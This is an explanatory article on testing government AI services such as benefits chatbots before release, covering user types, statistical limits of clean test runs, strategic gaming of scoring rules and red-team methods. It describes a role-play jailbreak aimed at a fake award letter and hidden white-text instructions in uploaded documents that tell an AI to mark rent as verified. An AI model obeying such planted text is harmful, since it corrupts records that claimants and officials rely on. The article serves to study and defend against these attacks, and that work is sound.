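# Testing Government AI Against Real Human Behaviour Before Release

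## What has to be tested, and against whose behaviour

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions about public services, score and sort cases, and carry out tasks such as completing a form. Testing before release means trying out such a service in conditions close to real use, while mistakes are still easy to correct. Real human behaviour is hard to reproduce in a test. Members of the public misread questions, leave things out, arrange their affairs around a published rule and sometimes try to break the software, and officials have habits of their own. A service that works for a patient tester who knows the rules can therefore fail for everyone else.

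The kind of AI affects what can go wrong. An assistant, such as Britain's GOV.UK Chat or the chatbots of New York City and America.gov, answers questions in ordinary language. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a system that retrieves relevant information and then has a large language model (a program that learned from text to produce text) write the answer. A scoring model takes the data in a case and returns a number or a category, such as the risk that a claim contains an error, and officials use it to decide which claims to check first. An agent takes actions as well as answering. It might fill in a claim form for a citizen, or change an address in an official's records.

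### The model and the system

The model is the trained component by itself. The system is the whole service: the model, its instructions, the data it draws on, any filters, the screen the user sees and the staff who deal with the results. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), Mibin Boban, who chairs a testing community across UK government, uses "evaluation" for work on the model and "testing" for work on the whole system, including interfaces and data flows. The distinction matters because AI can "work well in a lab, but fail in real-world conditions", according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO).

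The GOV.UK Chat team, for example, ran a red-team test (an organised attempt to make the system fail) during development and found problem answers that it did not believe it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, explains that the team therefore added a check on each answer. A guardrail is a filter or rule around the model that blocks certain inputs or outputs. According to the developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, input guardrails check for users trying to get round the rules or expose the hidden instructions, and output guardrails check for personal information, illegal advice or political rhetoric in the answer. Each guardrail is another request to a language model, so it can make mistakes too. Testing only the original model would miss both the improvement and the new source of error.

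Testing the model alone is quick, and it lets a public body reject a weak model before building a service around it. But Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current red teaming stops there far too often. They propose a second level that covers the whole system from first idea to retirement, including asking at the design stage how people might game the system or rely on it too heavily. They base their argument on the history of security testing and do not measure how many failures are missed by testing only the model. The GOV.UK Chat case does show that the two levels can produce different results.

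### The people a system meets

Boban illustrates test cases with a benefit for people with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. Suppose that this rule counts income before tax.

A confused claimant wants to follow the rule but has misunderstood it. She asks the assistant whether £19,000 a year is low enough to qualify. That is her take-home pay, but the limit applies to pay before deductions. The assistant replies, correctly, that £19,000 is under the limit. She applies and the office turns her down. An examiner who marked the assistant's answer by itself would give it full marks.

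Other people understand the rule but give the system little help. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on marketing research and records of real conversations with AI to sort such behaviour into four types: asking for something the system cannot do, wandering off the subject, losing patience, and sending messages that are very short or break off halfway. For example, a claimant might type only "rent help 2 kids", then lose patience and type "stop wasting my time". People who behave this way may mean no harm, but their behaviour markedly reduced the performance of the AI agents that Shim and colleagues tested.

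A strategic applicant changes what he does or reports to get a better outcome. For example, an applicant with £5,300 in savings might repay a £400 loan from his brother the week before he applies. That may be lawful, but moving the money into his brother's account without declaring it would not be. Boban's test cases for the rule include someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone with an income of exactly £20,000. These cases show whether the software applies the rule correctly, but they cannot show how many applicants will fall just under the limit once everybody knows what it is.

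An adversarial user tries to make the system fail, leak information or misbehave. On a benefits site, he might tell the assistant to play a character who has no rules, then ask it for a convincing fake award letter. This is a jailbreak, an input meant to make an AI system produce what its rules forbid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classes jailbreaks as direct attacks in its glossary (NIST, 2025), because the attacker is the person using the system.

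The attacker can also be somebody who never opens the service. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter from her landlord as proof of rent, and the landlord has hidden an instruction in white type for any AI reading the letter to record the rent as verified. This is called prompt injection, in which an AI treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. NIST uses the term more broadly and calls the hidden-document version "indirect prompt injection". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve his CV.

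The weakness is hard to remove because a language model processes its instructions and the uploaded letter as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them. David C thinks developers may never fully fix the weakness, and advises them to limit what the system can do once it has read an outsider's text. This advice matters most for agents, because an agent that is deceived may change a record or start a payment rather than just give a wrong answer.

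Testing also has to cover the officials who use the AI. A caseworker with sixty claims to clear might accept every "low risk" score without opening the file. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that one should have questioned. A colleague who distrusts the scores might re-enter a claim with small changes until the warning goes away. Both change how the service treats claimants, and testing only the model would miss both. Boban suggests measuring the override rate, the percentage of AI decisions that staff reverse, and treats a high rate as a possible sign of mistrust or of a poor model. A low rate is also ambiguous, because staff may agree with the AI or may have stopped checking its decisions. Boban also warns that people who are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes can gradually lose the skills they need to do so.

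One person can fit several of these descriptions during a single claim. The types are useful because they call for different tests.

### How public services differ from commercial products

Unlike a shop, which can aim its chatbot at the customers it wants, a benefits office has to serve everyone the law entitles, including people who read with difficulty, speak little English or use a screen reader. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 and the accessibility regulations for public bodies make much of this a legal duty, and Boban's framework includes checks for both. A good average score is therefore weak evidence, because the failures may fall almost entirely on one group, possibly the one with the greatest need.

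Claimants also often lack an alternative, since nobody can take a benefit claim to a rival office. When customers dislike a shop's chatbot, they go elsewhere and the company notices the lost sales. A poor public service can keep all its traffic, and the people it fails may give up, so a public body cannot rely on competition to expose faults that its testers missed.

The errors also have legal effects. A wrong refusal can leave a household without money until it appeals, and a wrong award can become a debt to the state. (US federal policy uses the term "high-impact AI" for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.) An assistant that makes no decisions can still cause this kind of harm if someone misses a deadline because of its answer.

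Finally, the rules must be public. A government cannot hide the savings limit for a benefit the way a bank can hide its fraud thresholds. Public bodies also disclose how their AI works. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record, gives the tool's purpose, the team that owns it and the director responsible. Citizens and courts need this openness to challenge a decision, but it also helps strategic and adversarial users. Testers should assume that both kinds of user have read everything published.

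### Methods of testing

Testers can try a system with these people, or with stand-ins for them, in several ways. Methods lower in the table generally cost more and come closer to real use.

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Question set | Testers put fixed questions to the model or the system and mark the answers. |
| Boundary test | Testers enter cases on, just above and just below each threshold in a rule. |
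| Simulated users | An AI model plays the part of a member of the public, often over a whole conversation. |
| Red teaming | People or programs try to make the system fail, to find weaknesses before others do. |
| Controlled experiment | Researchers assign people at random to different conditions, such as with and without the AI, and compare the results. |
| Field test | Ordinary people use the system for realistic tasks while testers observe. |
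| Pilot | A limited number of real users with real needs get the system before general release. |

### How much a clean test proves

If a team runs 300 test conversations and sees no serious failure, it can calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious failures, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

Let p be the chance that a single conversation fails. The chance that it passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A high p makes a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value of p for which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

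(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 test conversations pass without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 3,000 conversations without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. A single failure raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations.

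Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits it to the statistician Hanley and addresses surgeons who were claiming series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel, and calculated limits ranging from 4 to 120 in every 1,000 operations. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, which matters for a service with a duty to everyone. If 150 of a team's 3,000 clean conversations were in Welsh, the limit for Welsh speakers is 3/150, or 1 in 50.

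A limit that sounds strict can also allow a lot of harm. A service that handles a million conversations a year could fail in a thousand of them and still meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used language models process billions a day.

Software engineers arrived at similar arithmetic through work on nuclear safety. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, asks for 99 per cent confidence instead of 95, which raises the requirement for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,600 trials without failure. Littlewood also notes that fixing a fault may introduce a new one, so the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count from zero. By the same reasoning, a team that rewrites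 an assistant's instructions, adds a guardrail or moves to a supplier's newer model has a new system, and its earlier clean trials no longer count towards the 3,000. Few teams that adjust their instructions every week could run that many trials by hand.

### The two assumptions, and how adversaries break them

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about another. Teams can violate this assumption without noticing. Suppose testers put each of 100 questions to the assistant 30 times, producing 3,000 results. If the assistant either always handles a given question or always fails it, the repeats add nothing and the true limit is 3 in 100. Repeats do have some value because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, but they are no substitute for different questions. A thousand rewordings of one question, or a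 thousand conversations with the same simulated user, have the same problem.

The other assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood insists that test cases must be statistically representative of those the software will meet, and that reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another. The protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station was tested enough times to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the tests did not represent real operating demands, and experts who weighed all the evidence would accept only 1 in 1,000. A benefits service can have the same problem with far more ordinary inputs. If 2 per cent of its users write in fragments, and the assistant fails 1 in 20 of them, that group alone produces a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 across the whole service. A test set written entirely in full sentences would not reveal these failures,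 however large it was.

Confused and non-cooperative users make the second assumption less reliable, but better sampling can largely correct this. Adversaries violate both assumptions. An attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next message, so the five-hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Once something works, he can repeat it or post it online for others to use. He also looks for inputs that the testers left out. There is no fixed p to bound, because the rate depends on who is trying, with what tools and for how long. A red-team result is more informative if it reports what people of a given skill achieved in a given time.

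Even an attacker who learned nothing from each attempt would gain by persisting. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the equation above gives a script that makes 3,000 attempts a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Jones and colleagues get more out of a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces the bad output, instead of recording only a pass or fail. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a line fitted to the ten riskiest queries in a small test can be extended to a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. This improves on 3/n, which ignores near misses. But they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and the attackers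 in the misuse experiments did not adapt.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the test set differs from the inputs a model receives in deployment. If deployment includes a rare and risky kind of input that the test set lacked, the forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also used the method to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, using prompts from real users that a dataset had marked as toxic. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

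## Theory: how people adapt to a known rule

Before release, a public body usually tests a scoring model on past cases, because it already knows how they turned out. But the people in those cases had no reason to respond to the model, which did not exist yet. Once the public body uses the model to decide who gets a benefit, applicants have a reason to adapt to it. The test can therefore overstate how well the live system will work, even with thousands of fairly sampled records.

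*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books their parents own. In old records, that number is a good predictor of how well a child will do. Once parents know the school uses it, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure.

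A scoring rule can become much less accurate once people respond to it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a standard scoring rule in a setting they chose to illustrate this danger. Its average squared error rose from 0.25 on the original records to about 4,200 after the simulated people responded to the rule.

### Strategic classification

The standard theory comes from a 2015 paper in which Hardt and colleagues described the problem as a game with two steps. First, an agency publishes a rule that accepts some applicants and rejects others. Each applicant then decides whether to spend money or effort changing his features, the facts about him that the rule uses. He wants to be accepted without spending too much. The agency wants to accept the right people, judged by their original features.

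Let x be an applicant's original features and c(x, y) the cost of changing them to y. The decision f(y) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The applicant picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so he changes his features only if he can reach an accepted set for less than 2. The agency goes first, so it can work out these responses and choose the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

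Suppose a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 50 points, and anyone whose true score is lower is ineligible. Raising a score by one point costs 1 unit, and acceptance is worth 5. Someone with a true score of 47 spends 3 units to gain 5, and ends up 2 ahead. Someone with a true score of 44 would have to spend 6, so he doesn't raise his score.

If 80 of 1,000 applicants are ineligible but less than 5 points short, all 80 raise their scores to 50. The historical test finds no wrongful acceptances in 1,000 records, so the 3/n rule seems to limit the failure rate to 3 in 1,000. The live system wrongly accepts 80 in 1,000. Collecting more old records would make the agency more confident in the wrong figure.

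The agency could raise the cutoff to 55. An ineligible applicant would then need more than 5 extra points, which cost more than acceptance is worth, so all 80 stay out. But eligible people between 50 and 55 now have to pay to qualify. Someone on 52 spends 3 units to reach the cutoff, despite already being eligible. If there are 100 such people, spread evenly across the range, they spend about 250 units in total.

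This solution works only if each point costs everyone the same. Suppose an ineligible applicant who scores 46 has a good adviser, and each extra point costs him half a unit. He can add almost 10 points, so he clears the new cutoff easily. An eligible applicant who scores 51, but for whom each extra point costs 2 units, can add only 2.5, and the programme turns her away. No cutoff can admit her and keep him out, because he can reach a higher score than she can.

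Finding the best rule is difficult when there are many inputs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost depends on a simple difference between the starting point and the end point. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly as the number of cases grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. An agency with a complicated model therefore cannot count on calculating a rule that people will not game, and has to test candidate rules against the responses it expects.

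### When deployment changes the data

A prediction can also change people's behaviour when nobody is trying to game it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and their paper introduced the theory, which includes strategic classification as a special case.

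The theory starts from the idea that each model produces its own data once it is in use. Write Error(A, B) for the average error of model B on the data that arise after an agency deploys model A. A model S is stable if

Error(S, S) ≤ Error(S, M) for every other model M.

In other words, no other model would do better on the data that S itself produces. An agency that retrains a stable model on live data gets the same model back. A model O is optimal if

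Error(O, O) ≤ Error(M, M) for every other model M,

where each model faces the data that it produces. An ordinary historical test measures neither of these errors, because its data come from before any model was in use.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a simple version of the bank example. Suppose 70 per cent of a group would default if the bank made no forecast, and every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent add 1 point to the actual rate. The bank forecasts 70 per cent, and 72 per cent default. It retrains and forecasts 72 per cent, and 72.2 per cent default. The forecasts settle at about 72.2 per cent, which is the stable point. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is 75 per cent, even though only 72.5 per cent of the group would then default. Exaggerating the risk pushes more borrowers into default, which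 makes the group easier to predict, so a tester who looked only at live accuracy would prefer the more harmful forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. Without those conditions, retraining can go on for ever. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the standard rule was still alternating between two bad versions after 1,000 rounds of retraining. A rule that allowed for people's responses from the start had a squared error of 7.3 on the original records, compared with 0.25 for the standard rule, but its error fell to 6.9 in use.

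Live data can also mislead a team that already has a good rule. With the cutoff at 55, the records contain ineligible people below 50, eligible people at 55 or above, and nobody in between. The cutoff is stable because no other would make fewer mistakes on those records. But a cutoff of 50 would make equally few, and a team that went back to it would admit the 80 again.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) links stability to calibration, which means that forecasts match what happens on average. Forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration checks on the data they produce are also close to stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist, and instead considers a mixture, in which the agency chooses among several models at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal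 Model Deployments* (2026) reports that a stable mixture can always be achieved and, under the conditions of the early papers, reduced to one model. A mixture has a drawback for a benefits office, because two people with identical circumstances could get different decisions.

### Gaming and real improvement

Some people respond to a rule by changing in the way the agency hoped. Suppose that the 50-point programme rewards training. An applicant who takes a course to gain 3 points may become more employable, and accepting him may be what the programme is for. Hardt and colleagues would still count his acceptance as an error, because they judge the decision by his original features. Another applicant might game the rule by collecting certificates for courses that teach nothing, and gain the same 3 points. A third might invent a certificate.

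To tell gaming from improvement, a tester has to determine whether changing the input also changes the outcome the agency cares about. Studying for an exam is improvement because it usually adds to what a student knows, whereas buying books that nobody reads is gaming because it doesn't help a child's schoolwork. Past records often can't distinguish the two, because they show which facts occurred together, not what would happen if someone changed one of them. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) therefore covers improvement and causality together.

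False statements need a different calculation because they take almost no effort to make. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia led people to under-report them by 16 per cent in a later survey. The main deterrent to lying is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If acceptance is worth 5 units, a 1 in 10 chance of a 60-unit penalty should deter a liar who knows the odds, because the expected penalty is 6 units. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the lever missing from the theory.

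### Altered poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring households from 0 (poorest) to 100, using interviews about their housing, utilities, education, income and family. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. The government gave the formula to municipal officials some time after July 1997. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

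Camacho and Conover checked for other explanations of the pattern. A recession in 1999 made many people poorer, but it would not have clustered their scores on one side of the cutoff. General household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, showed no jump at the cutoff of 47. Camacho and Conover also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar. 97 per cent of them scored below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor.

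They roughly estimated that three million people had altered scores, and that this cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They could not say how many of these people were in real need, so some of the money may have gone to people who should have had it.

The evidence suggests that it was mainly officials and politicians who manipulated scores, although Camacho and Conover do not rule out lying by applicants. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits their explanation that politicians traded eligibility for votes. In Colombia, the person who could change a score most easily was often someone with access to the data, whereas the basic theory considers only applicants who change their own features. A tester who studied only applicants would have missed manipulation by people with access to the data.

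### A field experiment in Kenya

Colombia's records cannot show whether a better rule would have kept working once people adapted to it. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Their app imitated Kenyan lenders that base credit decisions on phone use. It recorded how people used their phones and paid them each week.

To measure how hard each behaviour was to change, the researchers randomly offered people money for changing one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. People also differed in their ability to change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile of ability finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

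The researchers then built rules to guess characteristics such as income from phone use. The standard rules used the behaviour that had best predicted the characteristic in the unpaid weeks. The robust rules also accounted for how people would respond, so they generally gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to change. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers randomly chose which rule each person faced and whether they saw its formula.

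The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, in US dollars, across all the characteristics.

| Condition | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Records from before the incentives | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, formula published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

An agency that tested the standard and robust rules on the old records would have chosen the standard ones. Those did clearly worse once people could see the formula, and their error rose by 23 per cent. The published robust rules had 9.3 per cent more error than the secret standard ones, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 18 per cent.

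These percentages may not carry over to a benefits office. The stakes were a few dollars a week, each rule used at most three kinds of behaviour, and phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income. A family that stands to gain health insurance has more reason and more time to learn the rule. The ranking of the rules is a better guide to what would happen in a benefits office than the size of the gap between them.

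### Secrecy or publication

Both studies support the case for secrecy. In Colombia, the jump appeared soon after officials learned the formula. In Kenya, people who did not know the formula often guessed wrongly. Of the estimated changes in their behaviour, 38.5 per cent went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when people could see the rule. Secrecy lets an agency use facts that are informative only while nobody knows they count. It may also protect people with little time or technical skill, who would lose out if better-placed applicants could study the rule. When Colombia's government began a second round of scoring in 2003, it kept the formula secret. Hardt and colleagues want rules that can withstand publication, but they accept that some cases may need secrecy.

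The first reason to publish the formula is that applicants whom the system misclassifies cannot check the calculation without it. People who believed that Colombia's system had misclassified them took their cases to the constitutional court, according to Eticas Foundation's *SISBEN welfare indexing leads to exclusionary outcomes*. European data protection law also requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

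Secrecy is also unreliable. Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day. An agency that relies on secrecy may get no warning before its rule fails. Secrecy also doesn't stop insiders, who can know a formula that applicants have never seen. Camacho and Conover cite research that found manipulation by individuals in Colombia's second round, despite the secret formula.

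The case for publishing a rule is stronger when it decides who is entitled to a benefit. An applicant needs to know the rule to claim what the law gives her, and the Kenyan results suggest that careful design can recover much of the accuracy lost through publication. Secrecy is easier to defend when a rule selects which claims to inspect, because a claimant can challenge the final decision without knowing why an inspector picked her file. But even an agency that keeps a rule secret should test it on people who know it, because some applicants will eventually learn it.

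### What a tester can measure

For each input, a tester needs to know what it costs a person to change it and what that person gains. In the cutoff example, dividing the gain of 5 by the cost of 1 per point gives a reach of 5 points. The tester can then count the ineligible people in the historical records who are within reach of the cutoff and report that number beside the ordinary error rate. If the value of acceptance rises to 8, the reach grows to 8 points and the tester has to count again. An applicant who describes his case to an AI agent in his own words can rephrase it with almost no effort, so a system that responds to wording is especially exposed to gaming.

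The most direct way to measure these costs is to pay volunteers to change one input at a time, as in Kenya. Asking people what they would do is much less reliable. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compared the two methods in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. For the behaviours in their income and intelligence rules, the measured costs differed by a factor of about 100, while the survey answers implied nearly equal costs. Predictions by outsiders may be more reliable than these answers. In the 2020 version of the study, 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond. They underestimated how hard the behaviours were to change, but the costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. An agency that cannot run an experiment could use such predictions to decide which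 inputs to examine first.

Measured costs still do not give a dependable forecast of the damage. The Kenyan model predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. The theory assumes that people understand the rule and respond in their own best interest, and many do neither. It also does not predict how long they will take to learn. The jump in Colombia kept growing for years, so a short pilot, such as Amsterdam's for its welfare model, could end before most people had adapted.

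Finally, the calculation covers only the ways to change an input that the tester has thought of. Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the most effective tricks and described them to participants, because people given more time might have discovered them anyway. An easier trick that nobody has listed would make every estimate of reach too low. Finding one requires people who are trying to beat the system.

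## Red-team exercises: people and programs trying to make a system fail

Red teaming takes its name from war games. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, American planners used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent teams attack classified systems to find weaknesses.

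Military red teams also argued against plans before anyone carried them out, and they could conclude that a plan was bad. AI red teams usually start with a finished product and try to make it produce something it shouldn't.

### The steps of an exercise

The organisers first write down what counts as a failure. For a benefits assistant, the list might include revealing another claimant's details, writing a convincing fake award letter, or telling an eligible person that she doesn't qualify. The list should also include unnecessary refusals, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question would pass. In a pilot that NIST (2025) ran on chatbots for television, cooking and travel, a chatbot broke its rules if it gave out prohibited information or held back permitted information.

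People who understand the likely harm should help write the list. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs AI tests, to test four language models for cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two online workshops before the test, in which experts from nine Asian countries gave examples of bias and voted on the kinds that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts ranked caste first, although the American test set the organisers started from had no category for it.

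Next, the organisers choose the testers and decide how much access and time to give them. A tester with only the public chat window imitates an outsider, while one with a staff account imitates an official or a contractor. Colombia's altered poverty scores show why a benefits office needs both kinds of tester. However, Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts overlook insiders. They also warn that provoking harmful content can distress the testers. In Singapore, 54 experts tested the models in person for half a day, and 308 people took part online over 12 days. The Singapore organisers hid the models' names so that a company's reputation would not influence anyone.

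Organisers need to record everything as they run the exercise, including failed attacks. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort they took and how often a failure was obvious. A contest's scoring also affects its results. In Singapore, testers earned three points for getting a biased answer with one message, two points for two messages and one point for three, because IMDA wanted short examples for later automated tests. Of the failures that graders accepted in person, 86.1 per cent took a single message. Biased answers were clearly easy to get, but the scoring had rewarded testers for getting them with a single message.

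Someone other than the tester should then grade the results. Singapore's in-person testers flagged 2,209 answers, and trained graders accepted 1,335 of them, or 60 per cent. Online, graders accepted 1,887 of 3,104, or 61 per cent. Some cases were unclear. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, one model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA thought the answer might be reasonable, because many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Graders had to call each answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and found that difficult in borderline cases. NIST let its graders say they couldn't tell. Across all the tests in its pilot, they did so in 111 of 741 verdicts on whether a chatbot had broken its rules.

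Finally, the team ranks the failures by seriousness, fixes what it can and tests again. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without this step "merely a performative exercise". The new test needs fresh attacks as well as the old ones, because a team can pass the old ones by blocking their exact wording. Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against people who adapt their attacks.

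### Attack success rate

Organisers often summarise an exercise with one number:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

This looks like a failure rate, but it depends heavily on what the organisers count and on how hard the testers try.

In Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries had three hours to get secret data out of seven simulated applications. They attacked each one in English and in a language of their own region. Every application held a hidden code, and a tester succeeded by submitting it. A computer could check each success, which avoided the arguments over grading in 2024. But the method suits only some kinds of failure, and can't show, for example, that an assistant gave misleading advice about a savings limit.

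IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four families. Depending on the family, between 22 and 48 per cent of attempts succeeded in English, and between 26 and 59 per cent in the regional languages. One family succeeded much more often in the regional languages (53 per cent, compared with 22 in English), two succeeded somewhat more often, and one succeeded less often (26 per cent, compared with 38).

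Counting testers instead of attempts gives very different numbers. Every tester beat at least one application in each language, but only six, or fewer than 8 per cent, beat all seven applications in both languages. None of these figures predicts how a live service would perform, because the organisers had built weaknesses into the applications, and one had no meaningful protection.

The success rate can also hide how much work an attack took. In an early summary of the results, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) compares two attacks that each extracted a secret from the same application. The English attack took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while the Khmer attack took a single question. If each technique counts as one attempt, the success rate is under 2 per cent in English and 100 per cent in Khmer.

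A low success rate is reassuring only if attackers get few tries. If each independent try has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, and about an 87 per cent chance in 100. Locking an account after 10 suspicious messages may therefore protect a service more than slightly improving its filter. For the same reason, IMDA warns developers not to treat one refusal as evidence that a system is secure.

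Grading mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) tested nine language models with an automated attacker and an AI grader that was right 92 per cent of the time. Suppose a grader with the same overall accuracy, equally accurate on failures and non-failures, marks 1,000 conversations that include 10 real failures. It will catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 79 others. Unless a person checks the flagged conversations, the reported failure rate will be about 9 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent.

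Organisers may define "success rate" differently. In its 2024 exercise, IMDA used the term for the share of flagged answers that graders accepted. This measures how often graders agreed with testers, and leaves out every attempt that the tester did not flag.

### Choosing the attackers

Different attackers tend to find different faults.

| Attackers | What they are good at finding | What they tend to miss |
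|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Faults that take skill or several steps to reach | Ordinary misunderstandings, and problems in languages they don't speak |
| Colleagues | Faults that depend on knowing the rules, the data and the office's routines | Faults in assumptions they share with the designers |
| Members of the public | Faults that appear in particular languages, cultures or circumstances | Faults that need long preparation or inside access |
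| Automated attackers | Faults that appear only after many repeated or varied attempts | Harm that takes human judgement to recognise |

Direct comparisons on the same system are scarce, so the table is based mainly on what each group knows and can do. The 2024 challenge in Singapore allows a rough comparison. Experts produced about 25 accepted failures each, and the wider group of online participants about 6 each. But the experts worked to a deadline, while the online participants could log in as little as they liked, so expertise may explain only part of the gap.

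Colleagues are the easiest testers to recruit. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats three common objections to relying on them: they may know too much about what they are testing, tend to use the developer's list of harms, and are often too alike. A benefits office could reduce these problems by adding a welfare adviser and some former claimants to the team. It would still want colleagues on the team, because an outsider may not know which field on a form officials never check.

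Contests also have rules that real attackers ignore. In the 2026 challenge, testers could not use brute-force attacks or work together. These rules make a contest fairer, but criminals can automate their attempts and share what works.

AI also makes attacks easier, because a program can do work that used to need a patient person. Lempinen and colleagues used one language model to help attack others, and every model they tested was vulnerable to some degree. A public body therefore cannot assume that a sustained attempt needs a skilled or well-funded attacker, and its red team should have capable AI tools too.

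### The CAMLIS exercise and public red teaming

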